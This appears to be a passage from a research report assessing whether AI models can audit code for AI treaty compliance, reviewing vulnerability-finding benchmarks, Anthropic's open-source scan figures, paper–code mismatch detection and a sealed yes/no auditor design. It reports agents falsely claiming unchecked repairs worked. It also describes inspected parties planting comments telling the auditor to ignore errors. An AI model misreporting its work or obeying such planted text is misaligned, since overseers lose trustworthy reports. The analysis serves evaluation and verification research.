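*CyberGym* (2025) is a widely used benchmark of 1,507 real flaws from 188 projects. Its standard version tests whether an agent can reproduce a flaw it has been told about, which is easy to confuse with auditing. The agent receives the vulnerable code and a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the program. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) explains that a task counts as solved if the input crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. A harder level supplies only the code. The best basic configuration in 2025, which used Claude Sonnet 4, solved 17.9% of the standard tasks, but that figure is too old to describe current models.

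A high score on the standard version would not imply a high detection rate in an audit. The description tells the agent that a flaw exists and what it is, which removes most of the search and any possibility of a false alarm on clean code. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a setup in which the agent can also submit inputs repeatedly and learn each time whether the program crashed. An auditor looking for a hidden training run would have no such description, and no crash to confirm a finding.

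*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this help. It was published in June and contains 920 flaws in C and C++ projects, whose median size is about 613,000 lines. In one setting, agents received a crash log and an input that triggered the flaw, and had to repair the code. In the other, they received only the project and its build tools, and had to find, demonstrate and repair a flaw. Agents in both settings had 90 minutes and a budget of $10 per task.

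| Model | Repaired the flaw, given the crash | Found and repaired the recorded flaw | Found and repaired any flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 22.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 15.7% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 20.5% | 43.8% |

When the cost limit was removed, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate rose to 26.2% for the recorded flaw and 62.6% for any flaw. The last column is the fairer measure of security skill, because these projects contain many flaws and the agent did not know which one the researchers had recorded. An agent could also stop after one success, so the middle column understates how often it might find the recorded flaw if told to look for every flaw. But a treaty auditor has to find the particular violation that the inspected party committed.

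Shi and colleagues found that in some failed attempts, agents said their repair worked without having checked it. The benchmark rejected these claims automatically because it runs the code, but an audit that relied on the agents' own reports would have accepted them.

### The newest models

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), dated November, reports the highest detection figures for searches without a description of the flaws. The researchers tested several of the strongest current models on 250 tasks, which they made by planting flaws of 185 types in real open-source repositories. The agent receives the repository and an account of the threats the system faces, but is not told the type, location or number of the flaws. It has an hour to repair them. A repair passes if it blocks the researchers' attacks without breaking the program's existing functions.

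Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.1% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 64.2%, with Gemini 4 Argon (65.0%) and Muse Wonder (66.1%) in between. The share of flaws found may be higher than these scores, because an agent can find a flaw and still fail to repair it. The scores also count refusals by a model's safety filter as failures. Of the 250 tasks, 230 were solved by at least one of the eleven models.

Given these results, the low detection rates of earlier tests may no longer hold for the newest models. But the tasks are too different to show how much of the increase comes from better models. Planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones, as Mahmud found for hardware code, and the account of likely threats narrows the search.

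*CWE-bench* also has no clean repositories, and an agent that changes ten harmless pieces of code along with the flawed one still passes if the program keeps working. The test therefore does not measure whether the newest models have become better at recognizing sound code, which GPT-5.5 did badly. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also excluded deliberately malicious code, the category closest to a violation that an inspected party has tried to hide.

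## When models report flaws in real software, how often are they right?

In 2026, several companies used language models to look for flaws in thousands of open-source projects. Unlike the tests in the previous section, these campaigns have no list of known flaws to score against, so someone has to check each report. In the largest campaign, reviewers judged more than 90% of the reports they checked to be real bugs. But the maintainer of one well-known project analysed 34 reports on its code and found that only six were security vulnerabilities. None of the campaigns measured how many flaws the models missed.

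### Anthropic's scan of open-source projects

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking skills. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities by 22 May and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and of high or critical severity.

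Anthropic (2026) has since kept running totals on a public dashboard, which cover findings of every severity and include those from other Claude models.

| Stage | Rated high or critical, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | not given | 3,635 |
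| Patched | 75 | 629 |

Outside reviewers checked 1,862 of the 5,087 reports in the November column. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and it warns that these may contain false positives. A report counts as acknowledged if a maintainer replied, even if the maintainer did not confirm the flaw.

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported findings by November. The rest were not necessarily false, because many maintainers are volunteers with more reports than they can handle. In May, serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

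### Why the 90% does not extend to every finding

Six outside security firms hired by Anthropic reviewed nearly all the findings, and Anthropic reviewed a small number itself. A firm reproduces the flaw, decides whether it is real and how serious it is, and then writes the report for the maintainer. Reproducing a flaw is stronger evidence than a second model's opinion, which many of the benchmarks described earlier use to grade results. But Anthropic acknowledges that a firm may wrongly accept or reject a finding, and its dashboard doesn't show how often two firms would agree.

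The reviewed findings were not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes those rated high or critical. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic: Mythos Detected 23,000 Potential Vulnerabilities Across 1,000 OSS Projects* reports that reviewers had checked about 1,900 findings, across all severities, by May. Only about 150 of these can have come from the 16,817 findings that the model rated medium or low, so reviewers had covered about 1% of that group, compared with 28% of the findings rated high or critical. The lower-rated findings could be less reliable, for example if the model gives low ratings to flaws that it could not trigger. They could also be more reliable, since a minor bug may be easier to confirm than a serious one.

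Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced, before any triage, so some of the 37,966 may be guesses that the company would never send to anyone. Based on the November counts alone, the share of candidates that are real could be anywhere from 16%, if every unreviewed candidate is wrong, to 99%, if every unreviewed candidate is right. The true share is unlikely to be close to 16%, but the reviews so far are not enough to tell where in the range it lies.

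In May, Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings with high ratings and estimated that nearly 3,900 were real and serious. This is more reasonable than applying 90% to all 23,019, because it covers only the group that the reviewers sampled. The estimate still depends on the 4,450 unreviewed findings in that group resembling the reviewed ones, and Anthropic does not explain how it chose which to review first.

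### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

The 90% also depends on what Anthropic counts as a correct report. Its true positives include real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because the affected code normally cannot be reached or the project never promised to protect against that kind of attack. Anthropic counts these because the firms judge a finding before the maintainer sees it. It describes the true positive rate as only one proxy for impact, and considers the number of patches more reliable but slower to appear.

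In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) describes a report on curl, the data-transfer tool he founded, which has more than twenty billion installations. He received the report on 6 May from someone with access to Mythos Preview. The model had examined 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the team considered the other an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that the model did not class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among those.

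Five reports are too few to contradict 1,752 reviews, and curl is unusual because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the preceding eight to ten months. That left fewer real flaws to find, which by itself lowers an auditor's precision.

Later evidence comes from OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October 2026 for open-source projects that apply to join. It uses the company's strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos, and sends their reports to maintainers without human review. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), professional security testers assessed 97 findings from an early version, all rated high or critical, across 48 projects. They found that 85 (88%) met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings,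 and 1 was invalid.

Stenberg's figures for curl look very different. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he said in November that he had received 45 vulnerability reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 6 (18%) were confirmed low-severity vulnerabilities and 19 were not vulnerabilities. Even if the other 9 were all vulnerabilities, the share would be only 44%. Some of the 19 may have described real bugs, which Anthropic's broader standard could count as correct.

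Figures from wolfSSL, a widely used cryptography library, show more directly how much the results depend on what counts as a correct report. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026) that wolfSSL received 74 reports from Anthropic's scanner. Two were false, and five led to CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The CVE count is only a rough guide to how many reports described vulnerabilities, because some projects fix security flaws without requesting an entry.

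These maintainers still saw some value in the rest. According to iXBT, Stenberg credited the scanner with helping to find one of curl's most serious vulnerabilities in recent years. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, another cryptography project, told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately.

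The stricter standard is the relevant one for treaty verification. A model might correctly notice that a training job has a misleading name, or that part of its log is missing, but wrongly conclude that the developer broke the agreement. This would be like reporting an ordinary bug in curl as a vulnerability. Stenberg's team corrected that kind of mistake, but a relying party that received only a one-word verdict could not.

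Some of these errors occur because the model does not know or does not apply the project's rules about what counts as a vulnerability. Nesbitt (2026), a developer working for the open-source security project Alpha-Omega, tried a couple of AI scanners on curl in May. Most of their output did not meet curl's disclosure policy. OSS Scanner lets maintainers specify which inputs to treat as potentially malicious and how to rate severity. A treaty could define its terms the same way, but the two parties would have to agree on the definitions before the audit.

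### VulnCheck's comparison with the public ledger

Outsiders cannot check most of Anthropic's findings, because the company withholds the details until maintainers have had time to fix the flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained about this after the May update, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He found something "fishy" in the data and objected that the company was asking readers to trust it.

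Anthropic publishes a ledger with a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. The hash is a short code computed from the full description of the flaw, including the affected code, the steps to reproduce the flaw, and any severity ratings already given by Claude and the reviewing firm. Changing any of this would change the hash, so when Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. This check cannot show that the finding was correct.

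About five months into the project, VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compared this ledger with Anthropic's claims. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, its researcher Garrity (2026) counted 2,736 ledger entries, against 26,153 claimed findings. Anthropic had marked 202 entries as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and 2 as duplicates. Because withdrawn and duplicate entries outnumbered fixed ones, Garrity questioned the 91.4% true positive rate that Anthropic reported at the time.

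This comparison is weak evidence against the rate. The number of fixes depends on how fast maintainers work, and most of the remaining entries were still waiting for an outcome. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit to the description changes its hash or when the finding duplicates a known issue, so a withdrawn finding is not necessarily false. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. These count against the project's speed, but they suggest the model had found real problems.

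Garrity's figures on severity are more informative. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Part of this gap would appear even if Claude did not generally exaggerate severity, because Anthropic prioritizes the findings with the highest ratings, which will include many that Claude happened to rate too high. But the outside firms also gave lower ratings than Claude, confirming a high or critical rating for 62.4% of the findings they assessed. A relying party that responded only to serious violations would have to account for this tendency.

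Garrity repeated the analysis in November. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the ledger had by then grown to 7,349 entries, of which 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. He asked how the latest true positive rate of 94.2% accounts for the duplicate and withdrawn entries. He also counted 217 fixed entries, while Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patched findings. Anthropic's glossary defines patched findings but does not reconcile the two counts.

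The closest thing to a reply from Anthropic is a note on the November update, where the company writes that many of its reported findings duplicated others. It marked these as duplicates and removed them from its totals of reports. Its definition of the true positive rate still includes duplicates but doesn't give their number. Duplicates can make an auditor look more accurate than it is. If a model reports one real flaw nine times and one imaginary flaw once, 90% of its reports are correct, but only one of the two flaws exists.

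### Validation by machine and by hand

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran a campaign with even less outside checking. Its system, NOVA, read the source code of 3,915 open-source projects over two months in 2026 and produced 14,090 findings. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs*, the system's own validation pipeline confirmed every one. Unit 42 has not named an affected project, published a CVE number or said when it reported any of the flaws to the maintainers.

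Researchers at Unit 42 compared NOVA's findings with public records and found that 85 matched a documented vulnerability. Most of these vulnerabilities became public two to eight weeks after NOVA found them, which is good evidence that NOVA can find real flaws before they are published. But the 85 are 0.6% of the total, and the comparison can't show whether the rest are real, since neither a new flaw nor an imaginary one would appear in public records.

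About 92% of NOVA's findings belong to categories that usually cause no crash, such as checking who a user is but not what that user may do. These flaws are harder for a machine to confirm than memory errors, because the validator's check depends on what the program should have done. NOVA also reported 4,141 cases in which an application's code reaches a flaw in a package it depends on, and for 2,776 of them it provided more direct evidence by running a working demonstration from the application itself.

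The total also gives a poor idea of how often a typical project contains a flaw. NOVA divided the projects into six groups by language and package system, and four of these groups produced more than half of the findings despite containing fewer than a hundred projects combined. The share of findings rated high or critical was just over a quarter under version 3.1 of a common severity scale and nearly two fifths under version 4.0.

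GitHub Security Lab, which audits open-source software, checks every report by hand. Its researcher Peter Stöckli describes the lab's process in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*. Before looking for flaws, the AI agent lists a program's components, the points where outside input enters and the actions that users can take. For most of these, it also records what the developers intended. A function that runs commands, for example, is not in itself a vulnerability if the library is meant to provide one. This step could prevent the kind of mistake that produced the three false positives in curl.

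A human researcher then confirms the bug is real, judges whether it is worth reporting, and prepares a demonstration for the maintainer. The team drops most lower-severity findings. It also answers maintainers' questions and helps write and test the fix. Stöckli says maintainers fix 95% of what the team reports.

This figure covers only the findings that remained after the researchers removed the agent's mistakes and its less important findings. Stöckli does not say how many findings they rejected, so we cannot estimate the agent's own precision. The 95% is also not comparable with the 12% of Anthropic's reports that maintainers have patched, because GitHub is more selective about the reports it sends and helps with the repairs.

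### Flaws that the scans did not find

A model could reach 94% precision by reporting a few obvious flaws and missing thousands of others. Measuring the detection rate requires knowing how many flaws the code contains, which nobody knows for the projects in these campaigns. The only evidence about the detection rate is what other people found afterwards.

When Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability in curl in May, commentators debated whether the model had performed badly or the code was in good condition. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18 vulnerabilities that a community effort had found after the model's discovery. Four were of medium severity and fourteen were low. At least one had been in curl for 25 years, so it was there when the model scanned the project. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*,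 then announced that the October release would fix 22 more, including one "rather significant flaw". The condition of the code therefore does not fully explain why the model found so little.

If only half of those 40 vulnerabilities were already present in May, the scan found at most about one in twenty, and an audit that relied on it alone would have missed nearly all of them. This is a rough illustration, since Stenberg's announcements do not date every flaw. It also compares one scan with months of work by many researchers, who were also using AI tools. Anthropic's own scans might have found more than the scan Stenberg received.

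The security company depthfirst says in its *Open Defense Initiative* that its system found 12 memory-corruption flaws in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, after Anthropic had run several hundred scans of it with Mythos. This suggests that running more scans may not be enough to find every flaw. The result needs independent confirmation, because depthfirst sells a competing product and had an obvious reason to publicise it.

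Anthropic does not claim its scans are exhaustive, and OSS Scanner returns to the same projects partly to look for flaws earlier scans missed. In a separate study of 25 large projects, covered in TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*, the company argues that searching for individual vulnerabilities never guarantees security. It recommends reducing the amount of code an attacker can reach, which lowers the risk from flaws nobody has found.

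The companies could roughly estimate a detection rate from data they already have. Unit 42 looked for NOVA's findings in public records. It could also take every vulnerability that other people reported in the same projects after the scan, keep those that were already present in the scanned code, and count how many NOVA had found. The result would still be uncertain, because flaws that people find and publish may be easier to detect than those that remain hidden, but it would measure misses, as the tests on known flaws do. Without such a figure, a relying party can take Anthropic's 94.2% as some reason to investigate when a model reports a problem, but as almost no reason to believe a verdict of "compliant".

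## Can a model tell whether machine-learning code does what its owner says?

Someone looking for vulnerabilities can rely on general knowledge of how programs go wrong. A compliance auditor must also check the code against a declaration, the inspected party's own account of what the code does. Code that contradicts the declaration may run perfectly. For example, a training script that processes twice the declared amount of data could look normal to a reader who had not seen the declaration.

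Published machine-learning papers provide test cases, because researchers often release code that is supposed to implement the method a paper describes. In the main test, the best models found 46.7% of the known real mismatches between papers and their code. A later system that compares paper and code in both directions found 80.4%. Both results come from small public codebases whose owners were not trying to hide a violation.

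### Three kinds of mismatch

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) is a collection of 635 mismatches between scientific papers and their code. Of these, 92 are real mismatches from 72 papers, which people had reported on the code's GitHub page or in a published attempt to reproduce the paper. GPT-5 created the other 543 by editing the code that accompanies 204 papers, half of them from outside computer science. A typical edit changes a few lines in one file.

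Baumgärtner and Gurevych include a mismatch only if it alters the method, and they sort mismatches into three types. In a *difference*, the code does something different from what the paper describes. One paper defines a model's confidence as the share of its sampled answers that are correct, but the code sets confidence to 100% if any sampled answer is correct. In an *omission from the code*, the paper describes a step that the code lacks. One paper has each machine in a network take several training steps per round, but the code stops after the first. In an *omission from the paper*, the code does something important that the paper never mentions.

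An undeclared sigmoid is an example of the last type. The paper's method adjusts each internal value *f* of a neural network to σ × *f* + μ, where small additional networks produce the scale σ and the shift μ. According to the paper, both can be any number. But the code first passes σ and μ through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If σ = 3, μ = −2 and *f* = 2, the paper's formula gives 3 × 2 − 2 = 4. In the code, the sigmoid turns 3 into 0.95 and −2 into 0.12, so the result is about 2.02. With the sigmoid, the scale can only shrink a value and the shift can only raise it. The program still runs normally, so only someone who compares it with the formula would notice.

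### What the models found

Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested 22 models released between June 2024 and February 2026, none of which is among the strongest of autumn 2026. Each model received the paper and the code in a single prompt and had to list the mismatches between them. The models had no tools to search or run the code. Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, compared the lists with the known mismatches. Its decisions agreed fairly well with human labels (F1 of 87.5%).

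The last three columns below combine real and synthetic mismatches.

| Model | Real mismatches found | Synthetic mismatches found | Omissions from the code | Differences | Omissions from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7% | 56.4% | 62.7% | 56.4% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% | 64.3% | 70.1% | 63.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 42.4% | 47.1% | 61.2% | 45.5% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 70.0% | 70.1% | 68.0% | 51.6% |
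| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1% | 48.4% | 46.3% | 49.7% | 34.4% |
| Nemotron Super 49B | 23.9% | 23.9% | 37.3% | 23.8% | 15.1% |

Because there are only 92 real mismatches, the true rate for the two best models could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 57%. GPT-5 wrote the synthetic mismatches, so its score on them is less informative than the other models' scores.

Every model in the table did worst on omissions from the paper. Baumgärtner and Gurevych suggest that these are harder to find because the paper doesn't list them. Everything a paper describes should be in the code, so an auditor can look for each item. But code always contains many details that no paper mentions, and the auditor has to decide which of them matter without anything in the paper to compare them with.

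This result matters for treaties because undeclared activity is an omission from the declaration. An inspected party hiding a second training job would describe its declared job accurately, so an auditor that checked only the declared items would find nothing wrong.

When the models reported a mismatch, they were usually right. For 20 papers on language processing and computer vision, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked by hand the 224 reports from three models that matched nothing in the dataset. Many were valid, and adding them brought the total for these papers to 129 mismatches. Against this longer list, GPT-5 had a precision of 88.0% and found 51.2% of the mismatches. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a precision of 94.6% but found only 41.1%, while GPT-OSS 20B found 55.8% with a precision of 69.9%. These detection rates are probably too high, because the list includes mismatches that were added only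 after these three models found them.

Some of GPT-5's errors came from ambiguous passages in the papers or wrong assumptions about what library functions do. One of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors came from recalling a formula from a different paper. GPT-OSS 20B often misread the code, for example by failing to match a variable to the symbol it represents when their names differed.

The longer list also shows how often honest research code departs from its description. The 20 papers average more than six mismatches each, even without minor ones such as wrong default settings. An ordinary paper probably has fewer, since these 20 each already had a known mismatch. Still, if a treaty counted every mismatch as a violation, many honest developers could break it.

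Baumgärtner and Gurevych consider missed mismatches more serious than false reports, because a human reviewer can discard a false report, while a missed mismatch gives false assurance. A relying party that sees only a verdict can't discard false reports. How often the models would wrongly accuse a compliant party is unknown, because *SciCoQA* has no papers whose code is known to match.

### From research code to a developer's codebase

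The median codebase in *SciCoQA* has about 39,000 tokens, or roughly 4,000 lines, which is less than a thousandth the size of a codebase with five million lines. Detection fell with length even within the dataset. GPT-5 found 77.5% of the mismatches when the relevant code was in the first 32,000 tokens of the prompt, but 50.7% when some of it came after the first 131,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 64.4% to 37.3%. An auditor with search tools would not have to read everything in order, but the repository tests described earlier suggest it would often fail to open the right file.

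The models may also have remembered some of the papers from their training. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych removed the paper from the prompt, the eight best models still found 20.8% of the real mismatches on average, compared with 39.9% when they could read it. They found some of these by reading the code's own documentation, but memory probably helped too, since most models did worst on the newest papers. Memory would not help a model check a developer's secret code, which it would not have seen in training.

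Models also helped to choose the real mismatches. A small model screened 10,636 GitHub comments, and GPT-5 extracted candidates from 171 reproduction reports. Researchers then accepted 124 candidates by hand. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each mismatch was there, with a human deciding when they disagreed, and 92 remained. Some of the other 32 were presumably mistakes, but this step could also have removed genuine mismatches that neither model recognised even after reading a description of them. If so, the remaining set is too easy, and the measured detection rates are too high.

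The same two models wrote the reference answers, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested whether the wording favoured either model's family. Scores differed by at most 3.7 percentage points depending on which model's wording the grader used. The test did not cover whether the selection favoured either family.

The dataset also excludes ordinary bugs, and it excludes wrong default settings if a user could obtain the paper's settings through a configuration file. Both exclusions make sense for judging whether a paper describes its method accurately, but they leave out cases a treaty auditor would need to catch. A bug could make a program undercount its FLOP. The number of training steps is usually a setting, so a run could exceed the limit using code that matches the declaration in every other respect. An auditor would need the records of the run to find out which settings the developer used.

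### Comparing in both directions

In *Dude* (September 2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried to improve detection on the same 92 real mismatches. They argue that a single model tends to start from a claim in a paper and look for the matching code, which never leads it to code that the paper does not mention. Their system therefore also starts from the code.

One agent extracts checkable claims from the paper. A second agent searches the repository for the code that implements each claim and marks the claim as matched, partly matched, mismatched or not found. The second agent can read too much into a vague claim and then flag code that does something else. To correct this, another pair of agents rereads the paper, makes the claim more precise and repeats the comparison, for up to two rounds.

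The system then works in the opposite direction, from the code to the paper. One agent lists the important parts of the code that no claim has covered. A second agent discards the parts that have little to do with the paper's subject and searches the paper for descriptions of the rest. If it finds no description of a part, the system reports an omission.

Liu and colleagues compared this with simpler arrangements, all using GPT-5.4. The published percentages imply the numbers of wrong reports in the last column.

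| Arrangement | Known mismatches found | Precision | Wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 58.7% | 91.5% | 5 |
| One model, told to check both directions | 64.1% | 84.3% | 11 |
| Several agents checking both directions | 75.0% | 74.2% | 24 |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% | 5 |

Dude found 20 more mismatches than the single model, made the same number of wrong reports, and used 7% more tokens. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, detection rose from 52.2% to 75.0% and precision from 84.2% to 93.2%. Across four models, the gain was largest for omissions from the paper, averaging 28.5 percentage points.

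The precision figures exclude valid reports that are not on the *SciCoQA* list, so they cannot be compared with the earlier ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the results, although it had also helped to select and describe the reference mismatches. Dude may suit this dataset unusually well, because its instructions use the same six categories as *SciCoQA*, including loss, data and training. But it also did well on 20 recent conference papers, making 45 valid reports and 3 invalid ones, compared with 29 and 3 for the single model. Nobody knows how many mismatches those papers contain, so this test does not give a detection rate.

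The step in Dude that discards unimportant code would need the most change for a treaty. Without it, Dude's precision falls to 74.3% and its detection rate rises by only one point, so it is clearly worth having for research papers. But it judges importance by the paper's subject. In Liu and colleagues' example, code that stores a model's numbers in a compact format matters in a paper on compression but not in one on a new architecture. If an inspected party declared that a repository was for evaluation, the same filter could discard a training routine as irrelevant. A treaty auditor would have to judge importance by the treaty's rules, whatever the declaration is about.

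### Cross-checking the parts of a benchmark

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar comparison to benchmarks for AI agents. Defects in these benchmarks would also matter to anyone certifying an auditor. Each benchmark task has written instructions, a reference solution, a script that scores answers, and a software environment. The researchers' system, BenchGuard, puts all four in a single prompt and has a model look for contradictions.

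In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, the audit found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators later confirmed. One task tells the agent to analyse one data file, but the reference solution reads another. A different task asks for drugs as chemical formulas in a text notation, but the scoring script looks for their names. Nine subject experts had helped review the benchmark and missed these defects.

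Claude Opus 4.6 found 10 of the 12 defects on its own, and four other models found 7 each. The 12 include only defects that the audit itself found, so these figures don't measure what share of all the defects each model can detect.

A second benchmark, BIXBench, is a fairer test. Experts had independently revised 17 of its 50 bioinformatics tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 13 of these exactly (54.2%), the most of any model. The abstract's figure of 83.3% combines the findings of all five models, which made 383 reports between them. At least three of the five agreed on only 11 issues (45.8%).

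Of these reports, 272 matched none of the experts' issues. Tu and colleagues reviewed them all and found 24 that pointed to strong possible contradictions, which formed five distinct clusters. Most of the rest were warnings about scoring, debatable scientific choices or minor points of wording.

All five models also reported a discrepancy that the experts had not recorded. One reference solution removes two samples from the data, a step its instructions never mention. This resembles an omission from the paper, the hardest type of discrepancy in *SciCoQA*. It was probably easier to spot here because the solution is a single program that fits in the prompt alongside its instructions.

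### Splitting a rule into yes-or-no questions

An auditor in a sealed facility could not release lists of mismatches like these, because they would describe secret code. The sealed auditor that Rowstron proposed in April 2026, described earlier, avoids this by giving one-word answers. In the full design, called Agentic Witnessing, a second model working for the relying party breaks a large question into small ones that suit such answers. An audit works as follows:

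1. The inspected party sets a maximum number of questions, for example 40. It then starts the auditor on sealed hardware, which issues a signed fingerprint of the auditor's software. Both sides can use this to check that it is the program they inspected.
2. The inspected party sends the auditor a hash of every file. If a file changes during the audit, its hash no longer matches and the audit stops.
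3. The relying party's model receives the large question, such as whether the code implements the system in a paper, and asks the auditor a first small question.
4. The auditor searches and reads the files, then answers true, false, unsure or error. A filter blocks any other output.
5. The relying party's model chooses its next question in light of the answer. When it has asked enough, it combines the answers into a verdict.
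6. Both the auditor and the inspected party sign a running record of every file the auditor opened. The full record, with the auditor's reasoning, is encrypted so that only the inspected party can read it.

Each reply is one of four possible answers and reveals at most two bits of information, so 40 replies reveal at most 80 bits, far too little to reconstruct a codebase.

The inspected party could still hide instructions to the auditor in its files, such as a comment to ignore errors. Rowstron acknowledges that the system cannot prevent this and relies on the signed record to deter it. But the relying party cannot read that record without the inspected party's help, so it would first need another reason to be suspicious.

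Rowstron tested the system on 21 published computer systems, asking five large questions about each. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes and used 38 small questions on average, or seven to eight for each large one. Rowstron only simulated the sealed hardware, and the auditor used Gemini 3 Pro Preview on outside servers. Rival states would be unlikely to accept that arrangement, and Rowstron notes that the smaller models that can run inside sealed hardware today are much less capable.

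The study doesn't measure accuracy against independently labelled answers, but its checks provide some evidence. When the relying party's model was given the right paper, it concluded that the code fully implemented the paper for 18 of the 21 systems. Rowstron examined the other three and thought the model was right. When the model was given a randomly chosen wrong paper, it correctly answered "no" to all 42 questions about whether the code matched the paper and had produced its results. This second test is easy because the wrong paper describes an entirely different system, whereas a dishonest declaration would be accurate in nearly every respect.

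A more realistic case arose by accident when an early draft of Rowstron's paper described limits on the number of questions before the code enforced them. The system reported that the code only partly implemented the paper and named the missing limits. Such omissions from the code were generally the easiest type of discrepancy for models in *SciCoQA* to detect.

The other three large questions were only about the code: whether it was complete and tested, whether it was of production quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Changing the paper should therefore not have changed the answers, but 18 of 63 changed, including five on cryptography that switched between "yes" and "no". If each question has one right answer, at least one answer in every changed pair was wrong, so the system was right at most 86% of the time on these questions.

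Rowstron also gave the same questions to Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the code. Its answers differed from 11 of the 105 verdicts, all on these three questions. In one case, the system had judged a codebase complete, but Gemini CLI found that the source files were empty skeletons. The comparison probably understates the errors, because Gemini CLI uses the same family of models and had access to the verdicts it was checking.

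### How errors in small answers add up

Suppose the parties split a rule into ten provisions, and the auditor says whether the code breaks each one. If each answer is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all ten are right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A compliant party would therefore face at least one false accusation in 40% of audits. The relying party could ignore a single accusation and require two, but it would then miss most parties that had broken only one provision:

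| Accuracy of each answer | Accusations needed for "violation" | Compliant party flagged | Party that broke one provision flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | One | 40.1% | 96.8% |
| 95% | Two | 8.6% | 35.5% |
| 99% | One | 9.6% | 99.1% |
| 99% | Two | 0.4% | 8.6% |

These figures assume that the auditor notices broken provisions as reliably as it clears sound ones. The results from *SciCoQA* make that doubtful. If the auditor noticed 60% of broken provisions and wrongly flagged 2% of sound ones, a rule that flags a party after one accusation would catch 67% of parties that had broken one provision and wrongly flag 18% of compliant parties.

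The calculation changes if the ten questions are steps in one argument. To show that an "evaluation" job is really training, the relying party might ask, for example, whether the job loads a checkpoint from the declared run, updates the weights and saves the result. If it needed ten correct answers to conclude there was a violation, it would catch 60% of violations at 95% accuracy per answer and 90% at 99% accuracy. False accusations would be much rarer, because several answers would usually have to wrongly point to a violation.

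Errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same model answers every question and one misleading comment could affect several answers. At 95% accuracy per answer, the chance that all ten are right could be anywhere from 50%, if no audit contains more than one error, to 95%, if the ten answers are always all right or all wrong. In Rowstron's design, each question also depends on the answers before it. This lets the relying party's model follow up when an answer looks odd, but an early mistake can lead it to ask the wrong questions.

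Splitting a rule also does not make every question easy. In Rowstron's audit of the system's own code, the auditor correctly answered all six simple questions, including "Does the root directory contain a 'prover' folder?" The question "Does any program outside the declared training scripts update a model's weights?" also has a yes-or-no answer, but the auditor would have to search the whole codebase for something the declaration leaves out. Its accuracy would probably be closer to the detection rates for omissions from papers than to its perfect score on the simple questions.

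## How well do models find the cause of an event in large logs?

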